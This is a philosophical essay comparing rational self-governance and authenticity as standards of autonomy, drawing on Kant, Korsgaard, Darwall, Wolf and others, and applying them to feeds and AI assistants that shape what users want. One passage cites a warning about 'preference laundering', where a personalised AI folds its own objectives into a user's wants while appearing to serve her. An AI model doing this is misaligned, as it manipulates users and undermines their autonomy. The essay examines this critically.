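# Autonomy as rational self-governance or as authenticity: how to judge systems that shape what people want

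## What has to be judged, and the two standards on offer

Autonomy means self-government, from the Greek *autos* (self) and *nomos* (law). People who claim autonomy for their region deny that outsiders may make its laws, and a person who claims it over part of her life denies that anyone else has the authority to run that part for her. Doctors seek informed consent largely out of respect for autonomy, and people usually appeal to it when they object to a state or a relative overruling an adult for her own good. The question of autonomy now also arises with software. Recommendation feeds and AI assistants may change what their users want, and a regulator, a designer or the user herself then has to judge whether the change undermined the user's autonomy.

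Philosophers offer two standards for that judgement. Under the standard of rational self-governance, a person is autonomous when reasons or rational principles govern her choice. Under the standard of authenticity, she is autonomous when the desire or value behind the choice is truly her own. Both standards have to account for the fact that something outside a person helps to cause whatever she wants.

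### The problem of outside causes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) states the problem in its usual form. Everything a person does is a response to circumstances she did not control, yet some influences leave her in charge of herself and others leave her in charge in name only. In politics the difference is often visible. If generals dictate which bills a president signs, an observer can tell the generals from the president. When the influence works through a person's own motives, there is no separate party to identify, so the judge has to decide which of those motives represent her.

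Suppose a woman wants to give a tenth of her income to charity. Her parents may have raised her to give, an advertising campaign may have influenced her, a friend may have told her what the money buys, or somebody may have brainwashed her. In all four cases the desire came from outside, and it can feel the same to her.

Upbringing rules out the simplest test of autonomy, which counts a preference as a person's own only if it started with her. Pugh (2020), in *Autonomy, Rationality, and Contemporary Bioethics*, quotes the philosopher Robert Noggle's remark that there is "no self before the socialization that creates it". A child has values before she can assess them, and if values acquired this way didn't count as her own, nobody would be autonomous about very much. Upbringing may still do harm. Some feminist philosophers hold that a woman whose wants reflect oppressive norms lacks autonomy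 about them, however strongly she endorses them. Pugh disagrees, but he does not claim to have settled the matter.

The same test fails for advertising. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, quoted in Mises Daily's *Galbraith Was Right About Advertising*, argued that an individual's urgent wants "must be original with himself", and that nobody can defend production as satisfying wants that it creates. Friedrich Hayek answered in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961) that innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that people learn the rest. Galbraith was writing about the urgency of wants rather than autonomy, but Hayek's reply also applies to autonomy. A taste for novels is no less a reader's own because somebody had to write novels first. Some ways of teaching people wants may still be worse than others, so anyone judging advertising has to distinguish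 a poster that states a price from a subliminal message.

Hardly anyone objects to a friend's advice. On Pugh's account, such persuasion works through a person's beliefs, including her beliefs about what is worth doing, so she can weigh what she hears. The advice can add to her autonomy even if she rejects it. Persuasion of this kind can also appeal to emotion. Pugh discusses Anne Barnhill's example of a woman who has embezzled money and returns it when her father says that he did not bring up a thief. His remark shames her, and the shame makes her see strong reasons against stealing.

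Brainwashing is at the other extreme. It and addiction are philosophers' favourite examples of lost autonomy, though they agree far more on the verdict than on the reasons for it. A thorough brainwasher can make the victim approve, so it is not enough to say that she would object if she could. Gerald Dworkin, in the *Epilogue* to *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988; online 2012), drew the contrast by asking who is responsible for a person's reasoning. We hold someone else responsible if hypnotic suggestion or deception has shaped it, but not if true information and rational inquiry have. Dworkin called this distinction practical, not metaphysical, and thought that philosophers still had to spell out its criteria.

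Incompatibilists hold that a person does not govern herself if causes beyond her control determine her motives, and that brainwashing is just a vivid example of this. They may be right about free will, but their view is of little help in judging influences, because it treats a friend and a brainwasher alike wherever both are determining causes. A bare list of bad influences is not much better. On the standard view in medical ethics, which Beauchamp and Childress developed, autonomy requires a person to act intentionally, with understanding and without controlling influences, which include coercion, manipulation, drug addiction and the like. Pugh objects that nothing explains why these items belong on the list. He borrows a difficult case from Rebecca Walker, who points out that love can control a choice quite strictly and the choice may still be a model of autonomy.

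### Reasons and ownership

The idea of rational self-governance goes back to Immanuel Kant, who held that a will is autonomous when it acts on a law it gives itself, and heteronomous, or under a law from outside, when its own inclinations lead it. Most present-day versions drop Kant's moral law and his metaphysics. Many require reasons-responsiveness, which means that the person can recognise reasons for and against an action, and would choose differently if those reasons were different. On this view, someone who cannot grasp what she has reason to do, or cannot be moved by it, cannot authorise her own actions. Pugh imagines a patient who refuses a life-saving injection for anaphylactic shock because the needle will hurt a little. She may know exactly what she wants, but it is doubtful whether she has weighed the slight pain against her life.

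The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* traces authenticity from the Romantics, who prized passion and individuality, through John Stuart Mill to existential philosophy. Mill thought that a person whose "desires and impulses are his own" has a character, and that anyone else has no more character than a steam engine. Unlike Kant, Mill and the Romantics did not expect everyone who thought for themselves properly to arrive at principles fit for everybody. In Harry Frankfurt's version, the most influential modern one, a person makes a desire her own through a second-order desire, a desire about which of her desires should move her. Another of Walker's cases shows the appeal of this view. A woman named Desiree feels an impulse to have cosmetic surgery, although she firmly believes that the practice is immoral and that people should accept women as they are. If she goes ahead, she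 acts on a desire she disowns, and it seems odd to call that self-government.

Pugh points out a similar disagreement in English law. Lord Donaldson held that a competent patient may choose whether to accept treatment even if her reasons are "rational, irrational, unknown or even non-existent". The Mental Capacity Act of 2005, however, requires that a patient be able to weigh the relevant information. In a later case, a judge found that a woman with anorexia lacked the capacity to refuse treatment because her fear of gaining weight overpowered all her other thoughts. Donaldson was speaking only of competent patients, so the two positions do not quite contradict each other, but much of the dispute is now about what counts as competent.

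Philosophers commonly handle this by dividing the requirements for autonomy into two kinds, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) explains. Competence conditions include being able to think rationally, control oneself, and avoid disabling illness and systematic self-deception. Authenticity conditions concern how a person relates to her own wants and values, and they often include a capacity to reflect on them and endorse them. Many theories include conditions of both kinds. Defenders of rational self-governance emphasize competence, and some of them, such as Bernard Berofsky, equate autonomy with a set of competences and don't require a person to identify with her desires. Defenders of authenticity require enough competence for a person's reflection to be worth something. Some theories combine the two approaches. In Pugh's own theory,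 a desire has to be authentic, and it is authentic if it fits with preferences that the person holds rationally.

### Three distinctions

People who argue about autonomy often mean different things by it. Moral autonomy, in Kant's sense, is the will's capacity to bind itself by a moral law that it gives itself. Personal autonomy is a person's government of her own life and choices in any matter, from her career to her playlists, and on most accounts an immoral person can have plenty of it. People confuse the two partly because of Kant's prestige. Onora O'Neill remarked that admirers of personal autonomy in bioethics "crave and claim Kantian credentials" while taking their ideas from Mill. Complaints about feeds and assistants mostly concern personal autonomy. Evidence that a feed has made someone more selfish may be a serious objection to the feed, but it does not by itself show that she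 governs herself less.

Autonomy can also mean either a minimal status or an ideal. An adult has basic autonomy if she is responsible, independent and able to speak for herself. Any plausible account has to grant this status to most adults, because legal responsibility, equal political standing and a claim against interference for one's own good all depend on it. Ideal autonomy, in which a person is as authentic as possible and free of manipulative or self-distorting influences, may be beyond nearly everyone. Anyone who mistakes the ideal for the minimum will find autonomy undermined in almost everybody, and so will have an excuse to overrule them. According to Pugh, a theory of autonomy can be so demanding that it denies authority to people whose decisions deserve respect, or so lax that it gives harmful decisions the authority of autonomous ones when they are not autonomous.

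Autonomy can be judged over a person's life as a whole or for a single desire. Some smokers run their lives well but are helpless about cigarettes. Dworkin thought the word properly applies only to whole lives, since it sounds odd to say that someone passes in and out of autonomy over a short period. Pugh does not find it odd, and his example is persuasive. If a doctor explains one procedure properly but fails to explain the next, the patient consents autonomously only to the first. A complaint about a technical system will usually concern one craving or one conviction. Such effects may add up, and a system that someone uses daily for years could affect the long-term plans that guide her other choices, but showing this would take separate evidence.

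### Freedom and well-being

A person is free to act when nothing stops her and, on some views, when she also has the resources she needs. Autonomy, in the sense that matters for judging an influence on preferences, concerns the wants that lead her to act. (Pugh uses the word more widely, and also counts the ability to act on one's decisions as a practical dimension of autonomy.) Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, report that practitioners of behaviour change justify their work by saying that they merely influence people, without limiting or forcing their options. That may fully answer a charge about freedom, but it doesn't answer one about autonomy, because a person with every option open may still be choosing among them on the basis of a desire that somebody planted.

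Well-being is also distinct from autonomy. Mill treated autonomy as one element of well-being, and he thought a person's own way of laying out his life had value because it was his own, even if someone else could have planned it better. A woman can therefore make an autonomous choice that harms her. An influence can also do good while bypassing judgement. Pugh cites prisons where violence fell sharply after the authorities exposed inmates to a particular shade of pink, though the colour was no reason to be peaceful. Whether an influence harms or benefits someone is important, but a judge must still decide separately how it affects their autonomy.

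### What a preference-shaping system may change

A preference-shaping system is a technical system whose outputs change what its users want, by design or as a side effect. The definition includes side effects because of how commercial recommenders work. Franklin and colleagues describe their makers as aiming at behaviour, in that they want the user to click, buy and stay longer. But behaviour and preferences each cause the other, so a system that keeps pushing on behaviour can also shift preferences, in a loop that nobody planned. Pugh argues that unintended forces can affect a person's autonomy in much the same way as deliberate manipulation, so the lack of a plan does not excuse the result. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) describes a possibility with more of a motive behind it, called preference laundering, in which a system's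 own objectives become part of what the user wants over a long interaction, and the system then appears to be serving the user's wishes. This is a warning about what personalised systems might do, and it does not rest on a measured case.

A system may change what people do, what they believe and what they want. A belief represents how the world is, while a want represents how it ought to be. Franklin and colleagues define preference broadly, as any mental process, conscious or automatic, that brings about a liking or disliking for something. Suppose a man starts running every morning after a month with a fitness app. He may be running for points that he can spend, and would stop if the app no longer gave them. The app may have convinced him that running will lower his blood pressure, which he already wanted to do. Or he may have come to love running. His behaviour is the same in all three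 cases. If the app changed his belief, whoever is judging it should ask whether the belief is true and how the app produced it. The app has given him a new end, rather than a new means to an old one, only if he has come to love running.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build the separation into a mathematical model. At each step *t* they track the state of the world, $x_t$, the person's preferences, $\theta_t$, and her beliefs about the world, $b_t$. The system takes an action, $a_t$, within an interaction structure, $m_t$, which covers the way it presents information, frames options and asks for input. Write $s_t$ for the first three taken together, the world, the preferences and the beliefs. The next $s$ is then a draw from a probability distribution that depends on the present one, on the action and on the interaction structure:

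$$s_{t+1} \sim P(\,\cdot \mid s_t, a_t, m_t)$$

Preferences are part of $s$, so they appear on the left of the formula, among the things the interaction changes. In a conventional model, they would be a fixed target for the system. Separating $a_t$ from $m_t$ also helps to assign responsibility, because the algorithm's learned policy determines the action $a_t$, while designers and institutions set the interaction structure $m_t$. Kanwal and Tran allow for beliefs and preferences to change each other. Nobody observes either directly, so a system or a judge has to infer them from behaviour, feedback and what people say.

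It is easy to confuse a change in behaviour with a change in preferences. As evidence that AI systems shape preferences, Kanwal and Tran cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users, in which altering the stream of posts shifted the emotions that people expressed. But expressing an emotion is a behaviour, and the result leaves open whether anyone came to want anything different. Lawmakers can make the opposite mistake and consider only behaviour. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written while the Act was still a draft, warned that rules about behaviour might let a system change preferences freely as long as no behavioural effect followed immediately. It proposed banning systems that "purposefully and materially" distort preferences, but the word "purposefully" would exempt a recommender whose feedback loop distorts them without anyone having planned it.

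Shaping what someone wants is not wrong in itself, whether it is done by software, a parent, an advertiser or a friend. Kanwal and Tran regard such influence as natural and unavoidable, and Franklin and colleagues distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation.

The judge can then ask five questions in a fixed order. The first, from the standard of rational self-governance, is whether the choice responds to reasons. The second, from the standard of authenticity, is whether the person endorses the preference behind it. Both apply to any preference, whatever its source. The third is how she came to have the preference, because brainwashing could produce someone who passes the first two tests, so her present state of mind may not be enough to judge by. The fourth is whether the system changed her conduct, her beliefs or her wants, because a preference can be defective for reasons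 unrelated to the system. The last is what follows if the answers conflict, as when a woman wholeheartedly endorses a want for which she can find no good reason, or has excellent reasons for a choice she cannot recognise as her own.

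## Kant's standard: acting on principles one gives oneself

The standard of rational self-governance began as part of a theory of morality. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant sought the supreme principle of morality, and he arrived at autonomy by asking how a moral law could bind a person if nobody outside her had imposed it. At the time, "autonomy" was mostly a political term. Darwall (2006) notes in *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will* that English writers began to apply it to individual conduct only in the nineteenth century.

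Kant's subject was moral autonomy, so his conclusions don't directly settle whether an influence undermined a person's control over her own life. But his argument explains what it takes to govern oneself, and it leads to restrictions on what other people may do to a person's will.

### From a free will to a universal law

Kant starts by defining the will as the capacity to act on one's idea of a law. Everything in nature behaves according to laws, but only rational beings have this capacity. A dropped stone falls without any conception of gravity. A woman who saves money every month because she thinks people should provide for their old age is acting on a principle, and she could state it. Kant's term for the principle a person actually acts on is a "maxim".

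Kant then argues that a rational will has to regard itself as free, meaning that its decisions are not determined by any "alien cause" outside it. Christine Korsgaard, the most influential recent defender of Kant's ethics, reconstructs the argument in *How We Can Be Free* (2024). The claim concerns what a person must assume while she is deciding. Kahn (2017), in *Reassessing the foundation of Korsgaard's approach to ethics*, reports Korsgaard's example of someone who believes that her every move follows a program. She still can't sit and wait to see what the program makes her do, so she has to ignore it and decide.

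Kant thought that a free will also needs a law, because it causes actions and every cause works according to some law. A decision that followed no principle would be a random event that happened to the woman, not something she did. But if she is free, the law can't come from an alien cause.

The rule "exercise" binds a person only if she wants to be healthy. Kant calls such a rule a hypothetical imperative and remarks that we can always be rid of it by giving up the aim. A will that takes its law from an object it happens to want, such as health, is heteronomous.

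The law also cannot depend on somebody's authority, because an order binds only those who already have to obey whoever gives it. Korsgaard's example is the rule that people should promise only what they intend to do. If the rule held because God commanded it, it would bind only those whom some deeper law required to obey God. If a law rests on no other law and no desire, only its form can make it a law, and that form is that it holds for every rational being. So a free will's own law is the categorical imperative, which is to act only on maxims it could also will as universal laws.

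The last step is less secure than it looks. Korsgaard points out that a "universal law" can be a principle on which everyone *could* act or one on which everyone *must* act, and that Kant never mentions the difference. The categorical imperative tests whether everyone could act on a maxim, and if the maxim fails, everyone has a duty not to act on it. In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant reversed his argument, reasoning from our awareness of the moral law to our freedom. He now held that nobody can prove the law or needs to. Korsgaard thinks the later argument is nearer the truth and that a sound one would combine elements of both.

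### The false promise

Kant's best-known example of the test is a man who needs to borrow money and knows he won't be able to repay it. He also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he firmly promises to repay by a certain date. His maxim is to borrow money whenever he thinks he is short of it and promise to repay it, though he knows he never will.

Kant grants that this might suit the man's interests for the rest of his life. To find out whether it is right, the man must imagine his maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in need of money makes such promises with no intention of keeping them. Lenders in that world would laugh at the promises instead of believing them, and the man couldn't get a loan by making one. So he can't coherently will both his maxim and a world in which everybody acts on it.

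The man's lie works only while other people mostly keep their word, so he relies on a rule from which he exempts himself. Kant objects to that exemption; he is not predicting that one lie will destroy trust. He thought that whenever we examine our own wrongdoing, we find that we want the opposite of our maxim to remain a universal law, with an exception for ourselves, if only this once. Some maxims fail in another way. A comfortable man who resolves never to help anyone can imagine a world where everybody does the same, but Kant argues that he can't will it, because he would be giving up help that he may one day need.

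Kant's standard would give strange results as a test of personal autonomy. The borrower may know what he wants, have weighed the risks and be under nobody's influence, yet he fails because his principle could not serve as a law for everyone.

### Inclination and passion

Kant holds that a person who acts on her inclinations is following a law from outside, even though they seem as much her own as her reason, because nobody gives herself her inclinations. They come from her particular nature and circumstances. Another rational being might lack them, so a rule that rests on them holds only for people who share them. Kant also thought inclinations were a poor guide. A person who tries to satisfy them as a whole, which is what he means by pursuing happiness, can't say consistently what she wants. Wealth may bring her envy and worry, and a long life may turn out to be miserable, so she would have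 to be omniscient to know what would make her happy.

The *Groundwork* claims that every rational being must wish to be entirely free of inclinations. Kant later took a milder view. In *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), which Allen Wood quotes in a note to his translation of the *Groundwork* passage, Kant calls natural inclinations good in themselves and says that trying to root them out would be futile and harmful. On this view, what matters is the authority a person gives them. A man may eat because he is hungry. His hunger makes lunch attractive, but he still judges whether that is reason enough to eat it.

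Kant's *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798) gives a narrower account of how an inclination can damage self-government, and it is more useful for judging influences. Kant defines a passion as an inclination that prevents reason from comparing it with the sum of a person's other inclinations when she makes a choice. He contrasts it with an affect, such as a fit of rage, which overwhelms reflection and then passes. A passion lasts, and a person can pursue it with calm calculation. In Kant's example, an ambitious man also wants people to love him and wants to keep his fortune. While he can compare his ambition with these other wants, it is an ordinary inclination. If he is passionately ambitious, he overlooks them and will risk hatred or financial ruin without weighing either.

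This account does not depend on the moral law. If an influence has taken away a gambler's ability to compare her wish to play with the other things she wants, she governs herself less than she did before, and even people with no interest in Kant's ethics can agree.

### Whether wrongdoers act freely

Kant held that a free will and a will under moral laws are the same thing. If the borrower followed his need for money and not the moral law, then his will was apparently not free, and it is hard to see how anyone can blame him. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick made this objection in 1888. He thought Kant had confused two kinds of freedom, acting rationally and being able to choose between right and wrong, and that responsibility requires the second. Kahn puts a similar dilemma to Korsgaard. If acting freely is the same as acting on universal law, then either everyone who acts freely satisfies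 the law, which makes it empty, or people who violate it do so through no fault of their own.

Kant answered in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) by distinguishing will (*Wille*) from choice (*Willkür*). Will is practical reason itself, the source of laws, and choice is the capacity to adopt maxims. The borrower, like everyone else, has a will in this sense, so the law he breaks is his own. His choice is also free, because an inclination can move him to act only if he takes it up into a maxim, a point Kant had already made in the *Religion*. His need for money led to the false promise only because he adopted a policy of making such promises when in need, and he could have declined to adopt it.

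This preserves responsibility, but "autonomous" now has to describe both a capacity that every responsible adult has and an exercise of it that wrongdoers fail to achieve. Kant also admitted that he couldn't explain why a being with this capacity would ever choose against its own law. Still, the distinction helps in judging an influence. A baker who fills the street with the smell of bread gives passers-by an inclination, and some will act on it against their better judgement. But the baker leaves their power of choice intact, unlike somebody who gives them a drug that makes them unable to refuse.

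### Whether we make the moral law

The idea of giving oneself the law suggests that each person enacts morality for herself. Most commentators think Kant held some version of this view, and many find it paradoxical. Kleingeld and Willaschek (2019) explain the paradox in *Autonomy Without Paradox*, quoting a well-known statement of it by Terry Pinkard. If a person has a reason to impose the law on herself, she is bound by that reason, which she did not impose. If she has no reason, the law is arbitrary, and she could presumably repeal it once it became inconvenient.

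Kleingeld and Willaschek argue that Kant never held the view that leads to the paradox. They distinguish the one Moral Law, the supreme principle that takes the form of the categorical imperative for human beings, from the many particular moral laws, such as the law against lying. In their reading, Kant speaks of self-legislation only in connection with the particular laws, and even then he means that we should act *as if* we were giving universal laws through our maxims. This is the thought experiment the borrower carries out. The Moral Law itself has no legislator. They compare this basic principle of practical reason to the principles of logic, which Kant also called laws without supposing that anyone had enacted them. They take his description of the Moral Law as the principle of autonomy to mean that it commands autonomy, not that autonomy produced it.

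Their textual case is good but not conclusive. They allow that some passages could support the older reading, but argue that none requires it, and that in context their own reading is more natural and makes better philosophical sense. The most difficult passage for them is Kant's remark that the will of every rational being imposes a law on itself, where he does seem to mean the Moral Law. They answer that imposing a law on oneself can mean acknowledging its authority. Others, including Wood, keep the word "self-legislation" but don't take it literally, which is much the same position.

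In *The Principle of Autonomy in Kant's Moral Philosophy*, Kleingeld observes that the principle had disappeared from Kant's work by the *Metaphysics of Morals*, and traces this to changes in his political philosophy. In the 1780s he thought a law could be just without the citizens' actual consent if it was genuinely universal, so a person testing her maxims alone could take the just legislator as her model. In *How Far Do We Self-legislate?*, Baiasu (2023) has reservations about this history and argues that even if Kant did abandon the principle, he didn't need to.

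No one in this dispute thinks that a person chooses what the moral law contains, so a principle can be her own even if she did not invent it. If a student sees why she shouldn't lie after a teacher explains it, she is no less autonomous about it than a student who worked it out alone.

### Korsgaard's practical identities

Many philosophers who admire Kant's idea of autonomy reject parts of his argument for it. The best-known attempt to rebuild that argument is Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1992), which asks what justifies morality's demands on us when meeting them is hard. One old answer, which she finds in Thomas Hobbes and Samuel Pufendorf, is that obligation requires a lawgiver with power over us. In her example, a university department can require its own students to take logic, but however good its reasons are, it can only advise a student from elsewhere to do the same.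 Kantians also trace obligation to an authority, but they place it in the agent, whose ability to reflect on her inclinations gives her a kind of authority over herself.

She exercises it through what Korsgaard calls a practical identity. This is a conception of herself, perhaps as a nurse, a mother or a Catholic, "under which you value yourself and find your life to be worth living" (quoted in Erkan, 2025, *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value*). Suppose a nurse at the end of a long shift wants to skip the last check on a patient. The wish gives her a reason to act only if she can endorse it on reflection, and as a nurse she can't. Korsgaard calls this test reflective endorsement. It is less austere than Kant's, because a person's identities are mostly contingent and many have no great moral importance. A desire that she endorses from within one of them is no longer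 alien to her, which brings Korsgaard some way towards the standard of authenticity.

Korsgaard's example of a person who lacks autonomy is Harriet Smith in Jane Austen's *Emma*. Harriet is seventeen and easily impressed, and the rich, confident Emma Woodhouse befriends her. When the farmer Robert Martin proposes, Harriet is inclined to accept. Emma insists that she will not advise her but makes her disapproval obvious, then helps Harriet write the refusal. In Korsgaard's view, Harriet is not autonomous, even though nobody forced her to do anything, because she lets Emma guide her instead of following principles of her own.

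Kahn doubts that Korsgaard's arguments can support any criticism of Harriet. Korsgaard concedes that the argument from freedom shows only that a free will must have some law. That law might be to act on the desire of the moment, or to serve one's own interests throughout life. It would be the moral law only if it covered every rational being. By that measure Harriet also has a law, which is to do whatever Emma thinks best.

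Harriet still differs from someone who takes good advice. A patient who follows her doctor's recommendations usually has grounds for trusting him, and would stop if he kept getting things wrong. Emma wrongly persuades Harriet that the vicar, Mr Elton, is in love with her. The mistake is humiliating, yet Harriet goes on deferring to Emma and never judges for herself whether Emma deserves to be followed. That is a defect of personal autonomy, which one can recognise without any view about the moral law.

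Korsgaard also tries to show that anyone who values herself as a nurse or a mother must value humanity, in herself and in everyone else. She argues that people have reasons to act only if they have some practical identity. They need one because they are human, and humans reflect and therefore need reasons. A nurse who left nursing would need another. So anyone who treats an identity as a source of reasons implicitly values her own humanity, and she has to value other people's because they are human in the same sense.

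Critics have attacked both halves of this argument. Paul Guyer, whose objection Erkan discusses, grants that a person may have to value her rational agency to act at all, but argues that she can still ask why she should care about being an agent. Kahn argues that even if fully rational choice makes an end good, as Korsgaard holds, it does not follow that the mere power of choice, which people often misuse, is good without qualification.

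It is harder still to argue from the value of one's own humanity to the value of other people's. An egoist can agree that his humanity is the source of his reasons but deny that anyone else's gives him any. Korsgaard answers that reasons, like the meanings of words, cannot be private, but this is a further, disputed claim. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected with the case of a Mafioso who lives by a strict code of strength and honour. On reflection, this man endorses what he does because it fits an identity that makes his life worth living to him. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him real obligations, but held that if he reflected further he would see that he had to give up the role.

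Perhaps he would, but he seems to govern himself in the meantime, and it is better to admit this than to make personal autonomy depend on such a contested argument. Korsgaard's account of reflection does not require the step to humanity, though its defenders need that step, or something like it, to explain why people must respect one another's autonomy.

### Autonomy as a claim

Stephen Darwall instead approaches that problem from the ordinary belief that adults have a right to run their own lives. He argues that anyone who claims this right already assumes something like Kant's autonomy of the will.

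Darwall's main example is a middle-aged woman visiting her parents, who urge her over her protests to eat her broccoli. When she was very small, they could properly have considered only her welfare. Darwall thinks their conduct is now objectionable because they fail to respect her authority to demand that they leave such choices to her. One might instead object that they are probably wrong about what is good for her, since making her own decisions is part of her good, but Darwall thinks their conduct would be objectionable even if they had taken that into account and were right.

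A claim of this kind gives people different reasons than a benefit does. Suppose that by interfering with one woman's choice, I could shock a bystander out of interfering with another woman's in exactly the same way. There will be one interference whatever I do, so if autonomy mattered only as something valuable to have in the world, I would have no reason on balance to hold back. But if the first woman has a claim against me, I still have a reason not to interfere with her.

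When the daughter tells her parents to stop nagging, she gives them a reason that rests on her authority as a free and rational person, not on the claim that the world would be better with less nagging. She assumes that they can accept this reason and act on it whatever they happen to want. Kant defined autonomy of the will as the will's being a law to itself, regardless of the properties of the things it wills. On Darwall's interpretation, this is the capacity the daughter assumes in her parents and in herself.

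Even if he is right, he has shown only what people who make claims are committed to believing, and a sceptic can reply that the belief is false. The argument does, however, help to separate the complaint that an influence fails to respect a person's autonomy from the complaint that it undermines that autonomy. If the daughter rolls her eyes and leaves the broccoli on the plate, her parents have shown her too little respect, but she is as capable of governing herself as before. An influence can also undermine a person's autonomy when nobody meant any disrespect.

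### What an influencer may not do

Kant's restrictions on influence follow most directly from his second version of the categorical imperative, which requires a person to treat humanity, in herself and in others, "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". By humanity he meant the rational capacity to set ends, choose means to them and organise them into a whole. The rule allows people to use one another as means in the ordinary way, as a customer uses a baker. But a borrower who falsely promises to repay a loan treats the lender merely as a means, because the lender cannot share the borrower's purpose. The lender would refuse if he knew that the borrower did not intend to repay him.

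This makes deception the clearest violation. The victim still reasons, but from false premises the deceiver supplied, so her reasoning serves his purposes. A victim of coercion may know all the facts but have no acceptable way to refuse. Korsgaard, whom Kahn quotes on this point, reads the formula as making coercion and deception the most fundamental forms of wrongdoing.

The same reasons count against influences that bypass a person's reasoning, such as a subliminal message, because she has nothing to weigh and so no chance to accept or reject what the influencer is doing. The prisons whose pink walls made inmates less violent would break this rule unless the inmates knew about the effect and agreed to it. If Darwall is right, the authorities can't excuse themselves just by pointing out that the inmates benefited.

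Kant thought it wrong to lie even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. Korsgaard argues that Kant's formula of universal law permits the lie if the murderer is hiding his purpose, while his formula of humanity still forbids it. She would follow the formula of universal law whenever strictly obeying the formula of humanity would make a person a tool of evil. Her exception would cover few attempts to shape what people want. A company that deceives its customers for the sake of their health, for example, would not become a tool of evil by being honest with them.

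An influencer may still argue, inform, plead, make offers, and present an honest product as temptingly as he likes. A woman who buys a cake simply because she craves it may be acting heteronomously in Kant's sense, but the baker hasn't wronged her, since she could weigh the craving against the other things she wants. If he had set out to give her a passion for cake, so that she could no longer weigh it against her other desires, he would have been bypassing her reason.

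Kant's tests examine maxims, the principles on which people act. A designer who deceives users has a maxim, and so does one who learns that a product is weakening users' judgement and decides to carry on. But a recommender may change what its users want through a feedback loop that nobody planned or noticed, in which case there may be no maxim to examine. Anyone judging the system then has to find out whether its users can still recognise reasons and act on them.

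## Testing whether a choice answers to reasons

Without Kant's moral law, rational self-governance requires only that a choice respond to reasons, which can concern a person's sleep, savings or friendships as well as her duties. Philosophers disagree about whether a person governs herself when she reasons carefully but is wrong about the reasons she has.

### The reasons there are and one's own reasoning

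*A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (Knutzen, 2020) discusses Alfred Mele's example of Connie, who chooses an investment plan while the company selling it systematically deceives her. Suppose she has compared the plans carefully and would have changed her mind if she had found a mistake in her sums. Her choice responds to her own reasoning but not to the reasons she actually has, because her strong reason not to invest has no influence on her.

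Some accounts of autonomy require only responsiveness to reasoning. A person must be able to assess and adjust her motives in light of everything else she believes and wants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that she can do this while holding all kinds of false beliefs about what she has reason to do. She can still lose her autonomy through indoctrination, because teachers who have left her unable to question her own attitudes are in effect governing her.

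Other accounts require Connie to be able to grasp and act on the reasons she actually has, whatever she believes about them. It isn't obvious why a mistake about the world should count as failing to govern oneself rather than governing oneself badly. The encyclopedia's better answer is that a mistake can lead a person to do something she hasn't authorised. Connie wants a secure retirement and has authorised a purchase that will give her one, but she hasn't authorised what she is actually doing, which is handing her savings to a dishonest company.

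The encyclopedia also offers Othello as a counterexample. He kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful, yet he is surely the author of the killing. According to the encyclopedia, we would hold him accountable even if he had been too jealous or too vain to respond to the evidence of her innocence. So a person can be answerable for an action without being able to respond to the reasons against it. But a man too jealous to consider the evidence may still govern himself less well than one who can check his suspicions, and anyone judging an influence needs to notice such differences.

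Knutzen uses both accounts. He distinguishes the reasons a person sees, the reasons her evidence indicates, and the reasons there actually are. Connie's beliefs fit her evidence, so she holds them autonomously. But they lead her to make an investment she has real reason to avoid, so she is only partly autonomous as an investor. Like Pugh, he thinks a person's autonomy can be reduced without anyone intending the harm, and bad luck would have reduced Connie's just as much as fraud.

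### JoJo

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, argued that it isn't enough for a person to endorse her desires. Wolf's example is JoJo, the favourite child of Jo the First, the sadistic dictator of a small country. JoJo gets a special education, watches his father at work every day, and grows up with much the same values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody coerces him, and when he asks himself whether he really wants to be this sort of person, he answers with an emphatic yes.

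JoJo acts on desires that he wants to have, so he meets the conditions that Frankfurt and others set for an action to be truly one's own. Wolf still doubts that he is responsible for what he does, since a boy with his childhood could hardly have turned out differently. She adds a condition of sanity, which requires a responsible person to be able to know what she is doing and whether it is right or wrong. She doesn't require people to create their own characters, because nobody does. Other people also get their values from their upbringing, but it usually leaves them able to see when those values are mistaken.

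Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share Wolf's intuition. They gave three groups of thirty students at Bowling Green State University different versions of the story and asked how blameworthy JoJo was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.8 when the story left out his childhood and 4.77 when it described his childhood in a country with no contact with the outside world. In the third version, JoJo also spent a year abroad at twenty-one and learned that other rulers treat their subjects with respect. The average for that version was 4.93, too close to 4.77 to count as a difference. So the students blamed JoJo less because of how he grew up, but they still blamed him a good deal.

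Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that even if JoJo does not know that cruelty is wrong, he may still be able to know it. Similarly, a technology user's strange opinions do not prove that she has lost the ability to judge.

A survey about blame can't decide what autonomy requires, and Wolf was writing about responsibility. A tyrant may manage his own life expertly, and if being blind to morality were enough to deprive him of autonomy, personal autonomy would no longer differ from Kant's moral autonomy. JoJo's case is relevant to personal autonomy for the narrower reason that his approval of his values is poor evidence that he can assess them. With his upbringing, he would probably have approved of whatever values his father had.

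The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Autonomy, ethical* (1998) describes a woman who has grown up believing that women should be subordinate to men and who, on reflection, thinks her life is a good one. Gerald Dworkin would ask whether manipulation, coercion or unacceptable conditioning has interfered with her reflection. If nothing has, then in his view her autonomy is compatible with any values. Other theorists would ask whether she can revise her values in the light of objectively reasonable ones, and they would take values that clearly damage her as a sign that she can't.

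### Recognising reasons and reacting to them

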